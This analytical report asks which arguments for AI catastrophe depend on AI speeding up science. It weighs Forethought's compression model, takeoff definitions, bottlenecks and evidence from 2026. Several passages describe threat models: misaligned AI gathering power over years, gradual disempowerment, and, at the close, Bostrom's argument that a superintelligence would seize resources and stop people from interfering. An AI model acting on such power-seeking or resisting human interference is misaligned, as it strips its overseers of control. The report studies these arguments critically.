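# Which AI Catastrophe Arguments Depend on Rapid Scientific Progress

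## What it means for a risk argument to depend on speed

Arguments for AI catastrophe hold that advanced artificial intelligence could kill a large part of humanity or permanently end human control over the future. The disasters they describe range from an AI seizing power within days to a loss of human influence so slow that few people notice it. Many of these arguments start from the claim that AI will make science and technology advance many times faster than before, which this report calls scientific compression. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably deliver a century of ordinary progress in under ten years. Leaders of AI companies make similar forecasts. If those forecasts are wrong, do the arguments for catastrophe still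 hold?

Some government officials have treated slower-than-expected AI progress as evidence against warnings of catastrophe. In 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI "czar", declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", using a mocking name for people who expect AI catastrophe. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, similarly dismissed the idea that human-level AI was imminent. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports both remarks, along with the reply of the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell that the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

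Writers on AI risk disagree about how much the argument depends on acceleration. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds the next, the "foundational premise" of the whole thesis. El Louadi's evidence about what AI can do is out of date, but that doesn't affect whether this claim about the argument's structure is right. Some of the most worried writers come close to agreeing with it. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, expects a self-improvement loop within two to ten years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* names that expectation as the group's biggest disagreement with people who think AI will be slow. El Louadi, a sceptic, and these alarmed forecasters therefore both treat acceleration as central to the argument, while Russell does not.

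They can't all be describing the same argument, and in fact there are several:

- In a sudden takeover, one AI system improves so quickly that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough power to overcome all opposition and take control of the world.
- AI could speed up the invention of new weapons, such as engineered pathogens, or put existing weapons within reach of many more people.
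- AI systems could suffer from misalignment, which means pursuing goals that their developers and users did not intend, and could gather money and power over years until nobody can take it back.
- AI could replace people across the economy, culture and the state, so that humanity loses influence with no single seizure of power (gradual disempowerment).
- A small group could use AI to grab power, because machines would do the work of the soldiers and officials whose loyalty a dictator now needs.
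- States could go to war because AI upsets the balance of power between them, or because they fear that it soon will.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* breaks a similar but longer list into numbered premises. Only two of its ten arguments include an explicit premise about speed. That is evidence against El Louadi's picture, but only limited evidence. For instance, the premise that highly competent AI systems will "gain the power to achieve their goals" gives no date or rate, but a reader may find it believable only when picturing a very fast machine.

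### Four rates

Part of the confusion comes from the word "speed", which can refer to at least four rates. The first is how fast AI ability grows, and the second is how fast science and technology advance. The third is diffusion, or how fast a technology spreads through firms, governments and daily life after its invention. The fourth is how fast society responds by passing laws, building defences, testing safety methods or negotiating treaties.

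These rates influence each other, but none determines the rest. Better AI speeds up some fields of science more than others. Forethought expects the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains in drug development and high-energy particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people widely use it, and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Electricity, for example, raised productivity across American manufacturing only two to four decades after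 factories began to adopt it. Such lags may be a poor guide to AI, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but that is weak evidence because signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory.

AI ability could improve quickly while diffusion stays slow. Suppose that a company's AI systems take over most of its research in January, and that by December its best internal system is far better than any person at nearly all intellectual work. The company sells none of these systems. Hospitals, ministries and factories are still learning to use a product from two years before, and the productivity statistics show nothing unusual, so an economist looking at them would say that AI is progressing slowly. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find this combination especially worrying, because outsiders would see little of the gain until the company decided to deploy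 it. They also describe the reverse case, in which AI improves modestly but the economy changes a great deal because firms adopt each improvement immediately.

A mild version of the first case has already happened. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic was so worried about the hacking abilities of its model Mythos that in April 2026 it delayed a general release and gave the model only to selected corporations so that they could prepare defences. This shows that the products people can buy are an unreliable measure of what exists, though a deliberate delay of one product is not evidence of an intelligence explosion.

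The distinction matters because different catastrophes depend on different rates. A takeover that starts inside a laboratory requires AI ability but almost no diffusion. Gradual disempowerment requires a lot of diffusion, because people lose influence only as AI takes over their roles. Slow adoption of AI by businesses is therefore strong evidence against early gradual disempowerment, but it barely affects the case for an early laboratory takeover.

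*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that maps the reasoning behind opposing opinions on AI risk, records the common argument that without a fast takeoff, society has time to observe early signs of human-level AI, debate them and respond. This is plausible if the signs are public, but if they stay inside a company, the extra time helps only the people who know about them.

### Speed, discontinuity and level

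People who say that AI progress will be "fast" may be talking about how quickly AI ability improves, whether it improves in sudden jumps, or what level it eventually reaches.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years to decades. Other writers define these terms differently, and *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects more than ten definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves "fast" for minutes, hours or days, "moderate" for months or years, and "slow" for decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the rate of today's world economy.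 A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could therefore still bring a century of scientific progress in a decade, so a person who rejects fast takeoff does not necessarily reject that possibility.

A discontinuity is a jump in AI ability far above the earlier trend. The AI forecaster Katja Grace, whose definition the same collection quotes, measures its size by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. Progress can be extremely fast without any such jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses older technologies to show this. Early guns were worse than crossbows, and they improved through the arquebus, the musket and the rifle. Progress sped up dramatically during the industrial revolution, but there was no discontinuity. Powered flight did arrive abruptly, partly because few people were working on it and partly because there are few intermediate steps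 between gliding and powered flight. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a discontinuity, since a chain reaction will not occur until many separate breakthroughs are combined. Whether AI will progress more like guns or nuclear weapons is disputed, and confidence that it will resemble nuclear weapons has fallen over the years.

AI could reach the same final level of ability quickly or slowly. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) gives figures that illustrate this. In one of Bostrom's models, as the paper describes it, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. If it doubled every two years instead, the same growth would take twenty years, and at 2 per cent a year it would take almost 350. Thorstad reasonably doubts that anyone can measure intelligence in this way, but a thousandfold gap between machines and people would be just as large if it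 opened slowly.

AI researchers seem to distinguish between what will happen soon after machines match people at every task and what will happen eventually. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked them how likely technological progress would be to accelerate dramatically after machines reached that level. The median answer was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. The survey predates the recent advances in AI, so its numbers are mostly of historical interest. Still, the typical respondent thought an immediate acceleration unlikely and an eventual one likely, and reporting only one of those answers would badly misstate their view.

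High speed leaves people little time to react, and a discontinuity in the curve means that systems just below the jump give little warning of what lies above it. If AI reaches a high enough level, people may lose even if they have had time and warning. The date when AI first reaches human ability is separate from all three features, because human-level AI could arrive late and then improve quickly, or arrive next year and improve slowly. Krishnan's remark and Russell's reply were both about that date.

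### Negating the premise

To test whether an argument depends on speed, we can replace its speed premise with the opposite, keep its other premises, and see whether the conclusion still follows and how likely it is. An argument is speed-dependent if the conclusion no longer follows, speed-sensitive if the conclusion still follows but with a different probability, and speed-independent if speed changes only the date of the harm. A risk can also be belief-dependent, meaning that it arises because people expect fast progress, whether or not fast progress comes.

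In symbols, let S be the speed premise and C the catastrophe. Then

P(C) = P(S) × P(C given S) + P(not S) × P(C given not S).

The test is about the last factor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent if progress is fast and 4 per cent if it is slow. The overall risk is then 7 per cent. Someone who learns for certain that progress will be slow should lower their estimate to 4 per cent, rather than drop it to zero or leave it at 7.

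Among the ten arguments on the AI Impacts list, "loss of control via speed" depends most clearly on speed, because it fails without rapid change. The argument is that advances in AI bring very rapid changes in technology and society, while people need time to make choices that are better than random. Events could therefore move so fast that no human choice matters, and a future that humans have no hand in choosing is likely to be bad for them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares this to stopping a car, where even perfect brakes don't reduce the distance covered before the driver reacts.

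"Loss of control via inferiority", from the same list, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, people hand most decisions over to them, and so people lose control of the future. No step specifies a rate, and if the handover takes sixty years instead of six, the loss comes later, so the argument seems not to depend on speed. But AI Impacts records the objection that people manage not to be overpowered by companies, and could likewise track which AI systems deserve trust and make them compete for users. If people get better at this with practice, a slower handover is safer, and the argument does depend on speed.

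The "catastrophic tools" argument depends partly on speed. Its premises are that some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, and that AI will both speed up their development and widen access to them. If the claim about speed is false, the claim about access still supports a weaker version of the argument.

A risk can depend on the belief that progress will be rapid, as well as on the progress itself. Forethought describes a leading military power that expects its rivals to develop truly effective missile defence, and feels pressure to strike before it loses the upper hand. The strike may happen even if the defence never works, because the expectation is enough to cause it. Removing this risk therefore requires assuming that the military power doesn't expect rapid progress, as well as that the progress doesn't happen.

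The test shows only whether a particular argument supports its conclusion, and other arguments may still support that conclusion. Thorstad applies a similar test to the best-known argument for AI catastrophe, which comes from Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its first premise is the singularity hypothesis, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. According to two further premises, such an AI may well have dangerous motives. Thorstad writes that anyone arguing for catastrophe without the first premise must explain how AI could come to dominate the world when rivals have had time to compete and governments to react. They must also show that less extraordinary abilities would be enough for a catastrophe, and give a reason to act now against a more distant threat.

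Thorstad doesn't say that nobody can clear these hurdles, and commends the people who are trying. The three hurdles concern different things. Only one, the time that rivals and governments would have, is about speed. Another, that AI would have less extraordinary abilities, is about the level AI reaches, and an AI that improved slowly could in principle reach the same level in the end. The third, that the threat is distant, is about dates, and affects how urgently people should act more than whether the catastrophe would occur. The singularity hypothesis combines claims about all three, so denying it removes much more than speed. Some arguments for catastrophe never relied on the hypothesis. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes one as part of the case it goes on to criticise, in which superhuman AI gradually comes to control the future because its greater intelligence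 lets it accumulate more power and resources than people have.

Keeping the other premises fixed can also be hard. If science stays slow because AI never matches human researchers, premises about superhuman ability become doubtful too. But if science stays slow only because laboratory experiments take time, AI could still become far better than people at persuasion, hacking and strategy. An argument may therefore hold if the acceleration forecasts fail for one reason but not if they fail for another.

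### Why speed would matter at all

Forethought argues that technology would undergo asymmetric acceleration, speeding up while human thought, conversation and learning went on at roughly their present pace and many institutions kept to their fixed calendars. If everything sped up together, Forethought notes, nothing important would change. The asymmetry explains why a rate of progress can be dangerous even when society could have handled each invention on its own.

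The paper illustrates this by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. In that decade, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test, and the Second World War lasts around seven months. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, takes 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

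That is one participant's judgement about one crisis, though the participant was well placed to judge. A better objection is that faster research would not by itself shorten a crisis, since ships would still take days to cross the Atlantic and diplomats would still need to sleep. Tenfold faster technological progress would more directly produce new weapons and new causes of conflict more often, so leaders would face more crises each decade and have less time between them to learn from the last one. This is closer to Forethought's other thought experiment, in which technology advances exactly as it did from 1925 to 2025 but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

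How far technological progress would outpace human decision-making is debatable. AI Impacts lists the objection that AI will probably also speed up the processes through which people take part in decisions. A parliament whose members can get a reliable analysis of a bill in a minute may well legislate faster. Forethought agrees that AI advisers could help significantly, but expects human brains and institutional schedules to remain bottlenecks. It argues that rapid change brings distinctive problems because human decisions would struggle to keep up, not that accelerated progress would be worse overall than ordinary progress.

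### A model of the unprotected period

A simple arithmetic model with invented numbers illustrates why the narrower claim is the right one.

Suppose that a new weapon is D research-years away, counted at the normal pace of science. The defence against it requires R research-years, followed by I years of institutional work that nobody can speed up, such as winning approval, training staff and building stockpiles. If research runs at k times its normal speed, the weapon arrives after D/k years and the defence is ready after R/k + I years. The world is therefore unprotected for

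I − (D − R)/k

years. A negative result means that the defence is ready before the weapon exists.

We can compare a distant weapon that is easier to defend against (D = 20, R = 10, I = 8) with one that is nearly here and difficult to defend against (D = 2, R = 20, I = 3).

| Speed of research (k) | Distant weapon, easier defence | Near weapon, difficult defence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (1) | ready 2 years early | 21 years unprotected |
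| Double (2) | 3 years unprotected | 12 years unprotected |
| Tenfold (10) | 7 years unprotected | 4.8 years unprotected |

With the distant weapon, defensive research finishes ten years before the weapon arrives. Institutional work takes eight of those years, leaving a margin of two. If science runs ten times faster, the ten-year lead shrinks to one year, but the institutional work still takes eight. The margin reaches zero at k = 1.25, when science runs only 25% faster, so an argument of this kind requires far less acceleration than a century of progress in a decade.

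Acceleration has the opposite effect on the near weapon. The danger is almost here and the remedy is twenty research-years away, so faster science cuts the exposure from 21 years to under five. Learning that AI will not speed up science should therefore make a person less worried about the distant weapon and more worried about the near one. In general, faster research lengthens the exposure when D is larger than R and shortens it when D is smaller. As k grows, the exposure to either weapon approaches I, the institutional delay.

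The model assumes that offensive and defensive research speed up equally, but they may not. Suppose the distant weapon can be designed largely by simulation, so work on it speeds up tenfold, while research on the defence depends on human drug trials and only doubles in speed. The weapon then arrives after 2 years and the defence after 13 (5 of research and 8 of institutional work), which leaves 11 years unprotected instead of the 7 when both speed up tenfold. Early preparation would shorten the gap. If institutions could finish seven of their eight years of work before the acceleration began, the 7-year gap would disappear. Forethought recommends starting early in this way, arguing that some reforms of slow institutions are feasible only before an intelligence explosion.

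The risk depends on how dangerous each unprotected year is as well as on how many there are. Forethought expects a technology explosion to raise the annual chance of catastrophe for many years. In the near-weapon case, 4.8 unprotected years at tenfold speed are safer than 21 at normal speed only if each is less than about 4.4 times as dangerous as a year at normal speed.

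## The claim of a century of progress in a decade and the ways it can fail

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of scientific compression. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists. Amodei defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that another year or two of current trends would probably produce it.

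Amodei has since widened the claim beyond biology. In November 2026, after Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq, he said that sufficiently powerful AI working alongside people could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* also reports his caveats that "all we have are early results" and that clinical trials will still take time.

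Other founders of AI companies have made similar but vaguer claims. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the pace of progress would look very different if AI could do a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, told The Guardian in 2025 that AI could be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster, a claim about society as much as about science. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's October 2026 meeting to expect rapid change. Clark (2026) introduces the speech in *Import AI 477* by saying that AI now works at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously, and that the singularity is in its early stages.

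All these people profit when investors believe such forecasts, which is a reason for caution. But Amodei, at least, seems to mean it. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, reports that Amodei has delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks and asked Congress to impose the same kind of brake on every competitor. (A law that slowed everyone would of course cost Anthropic less than slowing down alone.)

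Writers on AI risk often start from this forecast, as Amodei does in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking ten times as fast as we do, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. Most of the dangers in the essay follow from that picture, though Amodei concedes that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines. MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper for Forethought is more useful for testing the premise because it derives the forecast from an explicit model.

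### From research effort to progress

Forethought's argument starts by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by at most about 4 per cent a year. AI research effort, which the paper measures by the number of human researchers who would make the same contribution, grows much faster. Each year, companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running AI systems and need about a tenth as much to run a system of a given ability, so they can run about 25 times as many equally capable systems.

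While AI contributes little to research, this growth barely affects total research effort. The total starts to climb steeply at parity, the point at which AI systems can together do nearly all the thinking work that human researchers do. From then on, it grows at roughly the AI rate.

Twice as many researchers don't make twice as much progress, however. To allow for this, the paper uses an idea production function, a formula with which economists relate research effort to technological progress:

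growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is the number of effective researchers, and α is a constant. The two exponents stand for two kinds of diminishing returns:

- λ represents "stepping on toes", the tendency of researchers working at the same time to duplicate each other's work. The paper assumes a value of 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers speed up progress only about thirtyfold.
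- β represents "fishing out", the tendency of people to make the easy discoveries first. The paper takes a value of 2.4 from a study of the economy between 1930 and 2015. Each doubling of the technology level then cuts the pace of progress by a factor of about five, and restoring the old pace takes about nine times as many researchers.

When the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, the formula gives technological growth of 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year. At that rate, the level of technology rises by a factor of about 3.5 in a century.

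Making a century of progress in a decade means making progress ten times faster. To reach that speed overnight, the world would need 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as many researchers. Their number would then have to grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up the pace as discoveries get harder, which is another 29-fold over the decade. Together, these increases come to about 620-fold. If effort climbs smoothly instead, it has to roughly double every year, which comes to about a thousandfold over the decade.

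Forethought's conservative scenario supplies far more than that. It assumes that parity arrives just as shortages of electricity stop companies from training larger models, and that AI never sets off a feedback loop by speeding up AI research. Computing power for running AI still doubles every year, and algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, and the model yields more than three hundred years of progress. (At one point the paper gives its conservative figure as ten billion, but the scenario's own numbers multiply out to ten million.)

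The simple version of the model treats research as pure thought. To allow for experiments, a note in the paper replaces S with C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 comes from the share of research spending that goes on labour. If P doesn't grow, thinking must jump about 80-fold to make progress ten times faster, and then grow by 57 per cent a year. The total increase over the decade is roughly 7,000-fold, and the paper assumes 10,000-fold to be safe.

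| Growth in research effort over ten years | Factor |
|---|---|
| Required if research were all thinking | about 600 to 1,000 |
| Required with the allowance for experiments | 10,000 |
| Supplied if only the computing power for running AI keeps doubling | about 1,000 |
| Supplied in the conservative scenario, with no feedback loop | 10 million |
| Supplied in the aggressive scenario, with a feedback loop | 100 trillion |

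The argument for a century of progress in a decade doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. In the simple model, growth in computing power would be roughly enough even if algorithms stopped improving on the day of parity.

The paper also claims that total research effort would grow far more rapidly than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. This is true, but much weaker than the claim of a century of progress in a decade. A hundredth of the present rate is growth of about 24 per cent a year, and at that rate the formula gives only a little over twenty years of progress in the decade after parity.

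The claim can fail in four ways. AI may never reach parity, physical experiments may hold science back, AI may not speed up AI research enough to start a feedback loop, or discoveries may come quickly but spread slowly.

### No parity

AI systems do best on self-contained, well-defined tasks with quick feedback. Forethought acknowledges that real research is different, since researchers have to choose which questions to pursue, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for a result. AI might get very good at self-contained tasks but stay mediocre at research.

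Even a small share of work left to humans would limit how much AI could speed up research. Thorstad borrows a point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad applies this to algorithms, but it applies equally well to research. If people still have to do a tenth of the work on every project, even infinitely fast AI would speed up research at most tenfold, and less if discoveries get harder. A century of progress in a decade therefore requires AI to take over more than nine-tenths of research.

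The best reply is that AI's weaknesses have kept disappearing and nothing obvious stops the trend. Puel notes that OpenAI's latest data on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, show no sign of a plateau. It would be odd to be very confident that choosing good research questions is the one skill AI won't acquire. Thorstad, though sceptical, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence.

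### Slow experiments

Amodei lists several limits on what intelligence can do, including missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and customs, physics, and the speed at which cells divide. Drug research shows how severe such limits can be. According to Thorstad, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

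Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates an agent searching for useful discoveries among many dead ends. A more intelligent agent picks promising hypotheses more often, but its tests take just as long. When Luuk made the tests a hundred times slower, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed about 95 times as long to finish.

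This is a good argument against an AI that invents new physical technologies within days, but a poor one against a century of progress in a decade. In the slow-testing simulation, the superintelligent agent still finished almost nine times faster than an ordinary one. Luuk set the agents' abilities so that nine was the maximum, so the number isn't a forecast, but it is close to the speed-up that Amodei predicts. The simulated agents also choose one hypothesis at a time, whereas real laboratories can test thousands at once.

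Amodei relies heavily on this last point. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that many of these discoveries don't depend on each other. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Amodei thinks they lacked insight rather than laboratory time. He also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so measuring their benefit takes huge studies. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months.

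I find it helpful to separate delay from capacity here.

 

If every trial takes five years but ten times as many run at once, new treatments arrive ten times as fast after a five-year delay. Long trials therefore postpone the acceleration but do not prevent it. The acceleration fails only if patients, clinics or equipment run short, or if each discovery depends on the one before. Amodei accepts that some discoveries do depend on earlier ones, which is why he is very sceptical of a century of progress in a single year.

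Whether capacity runs short depends on how well thinking can replace equipment. Forethought's formula is generous on this point, since it implies that enough extra thought can make up for any shortage of laboratories. Economists call the measure of this the elasticity of substitution, and in Forethought's formula it is 1. If it were 0.5, with the same 70/30 weights and a fixed stock of equipment, even infinite thinking would raise effective research effort only 3.3-fold and make progress about 2.5 times as fast, so the ten-million-fold growth in AI effort would make little difference. Nobody knows the right value for a world with vastly more thinking than equipment, because no such world has existed.

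The paper tests one harsher case, which the economist Phil Trammell suggested. Each extra researcher adds less than the last, because soon there is little to do except wait for experiments. A ten million-fold rise in research effort then lifts technological growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year, but only once the whole rise has happened. If effort climbs steadily over the decade, growth averages about 10.6 per cent, which amounts to roughly 70 years of progress in ten. These figures ignore fishing out, the tendency for new ideas to get harder to find, and the authors admit that their case is no longer clear under these assumptions.

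Forethought also replies that AI could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to designing the most informative experiments, and that simulations could replace some physical tests in fields such as materials science. It adds that companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and, later, robots to run them. These replies seem right but incomplete, because building laboratories also takes time.

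The paper also argues that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation even if medicine stood still. This argument is less convincing because, as the paper notes, a sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy. The risk of catastrophe also depends on which fields speed up, since a century of progress in pure mathematics would not by itself give anyone a new weapon.

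### No feedback loop

An intelligence explosion requires more than AI that helps to improve AI. Forethought gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including those designing better photocopiers. In principle this started a feedback loop, but the loop died out almost at once.

AI research could also slow down. If the first AI researchers double the performance of the next generation, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, progress slows from the start. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance, many times in a row. Studies of several kinds of software suggest that performance has generally more than doubled with each doubling of effort, and on that basis Forethought gives a feedback loop roughly even odds.

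Thorstad thinks such loops slow down. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling only because companies spent vastly more on research. Thorstad also warns against assuming that a curve will stay steep because it has been steep so far. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population growth, and the curve reached infinity in 2026.

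Some of Thorstad's evidence is weaker than it looks. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point gap means roughly ten-to-one odds against the weaker player, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. The fall in semiconductor productivity is better evidence, though in a feedback loop AI would supply the extra researchers that the industry had to hire. The dispute is about whether AI research effort would grow faster than the problems get harder.

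Computing power may determine whether AI can produce a century of progress in a decade. AI researchers need to run experiments on expensive chips, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this bottleneck with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, researchers and computing power substitute for each other easily, which would allow an intelligence explosion through better software alone. The other version accounts for the ever larger models that frontier experiments need, and it implies that adding researchers helps little without adding computing power, and vice versa. Ten years of data from four companies is too little to show which version is right, so giving them even odds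 seems about right.

If the feedback loop fails, the forecast of a century in a decade can still come true, because Forethought's conservative scenario doesn't include the loop. Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis. He sets aside weaker economic claims about growth, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration, so a reader could accept everything in his paper and still expect science to move ten times faster.

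### Slow diffusion

Discoveries can also come quickly but go unused. Amodei says regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, though both technologies worked well. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", also expect its effects to be limited by how quickly people and organisations adapt.

Routine scheduling rules sometimes cause delays, even in an emergency. Forethought describes how the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, while thousands of people were dying every day. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

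As in clinical trials, a delay has a different effect from a limit on capacity. If every invention takes twenty years to spread, a century of inventions made in one decade will still transform daily life over about a decade, starting twenty years later. Slow diffusion spreads the changes over a longer period only if society can absorb a limited number at once, for instance because a regulator has the staff to assess fifty new drugs a year and receives five hundred. Such limits seem likely in medicine and construction, and much less likely in software. Amodei adds that medicine has a better record than most fields of putting inventions to use.

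Slow diffusion does not refute the forecast as stated either, because the forecast is about what people will know how to do. But if diffusion is slow, the forecast could come true years before most people notice.

### The evidence in late 2026

Mathematics has sped up sharply. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). In November, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and that further proofs have followed quickly.

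These results make it hard to argue that AI can't do original research, but they are weaker evidence that AI matches human researchers across science. Mathematicians had already chosen these problems and stated them precisely, and software can check a proof without the delay of a lab experiment, such as waiting for cells to grow. Even with those advantages, OpenAI's model made progress on only about one in eleven of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

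The clearest measured speed-up in biology is in a single step, predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has produced more than 200 million predicted structures, and Forethought estimates that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to match what it did in one year. But knowing a protein's shape is a long way from having a drug, and Forethought cautions that AlphaFold doesn't fully predict how a protein behaves. Amodei said in November that researchers in drug design, cancer genetics and the administration of clinical trials were using Claude to work in a fraction of the time they would have needed a few years ago. He was describing his own company's product, and his claim concerns tasks rather than finished treatments. The pattern so far fits the objection that slow experiments limit progress, but Amodei would also expect to see it at the beginning of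 an acceleration.

The evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

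The two statements may be compatible. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could be contributing a great deal while only keeping progress on its old trend. The interview also came several weeks after the report, and a chief executive has reasons to sound impressive. Neither statement shows the self-accelerating progress that an intelligence explosion requires.

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports one group's finding that Anthropic is developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year. More money and more chips could explain part of the speedup. According to Puel, most recent outside reports can't rule out that automation will drastically accelerate AI research within one or two years. That is a weak claim, but a few years ago hardly anyone would have thought the possibility worth checking.

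Forecasters' records give some reason to take the bolder predictions seriously. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

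This should make people less confident that AI will fall short of parity, and less inclined to dismiss company leaders as salesmen. It is much less relevant to the other ways the claim can fail, because test scores and revenue, which make up much of what Todd scored, can rise sharply without clinical trials getting any faster.

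## Sudden takeover by a single AI system

Bostrom set out the argument for a sudden takeover at length in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the argument formally. Its conclusion is that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, and that the extinction of human civilisation is a plausible default outcome of one. The main premises are:

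1. An AI system could set off an intelligence explosion and become far more intelligent than any person.
2. The first system to do so could gain a decisive strategic advantage over every other intelligence, human or artificial.
3. It would have the mental and physical means to bring any resources on Earth, including people, under its control.
4. Its intelligence would not guarantee that it had good goals.
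5. Almost whatever its goals were, it would have reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from interfering.

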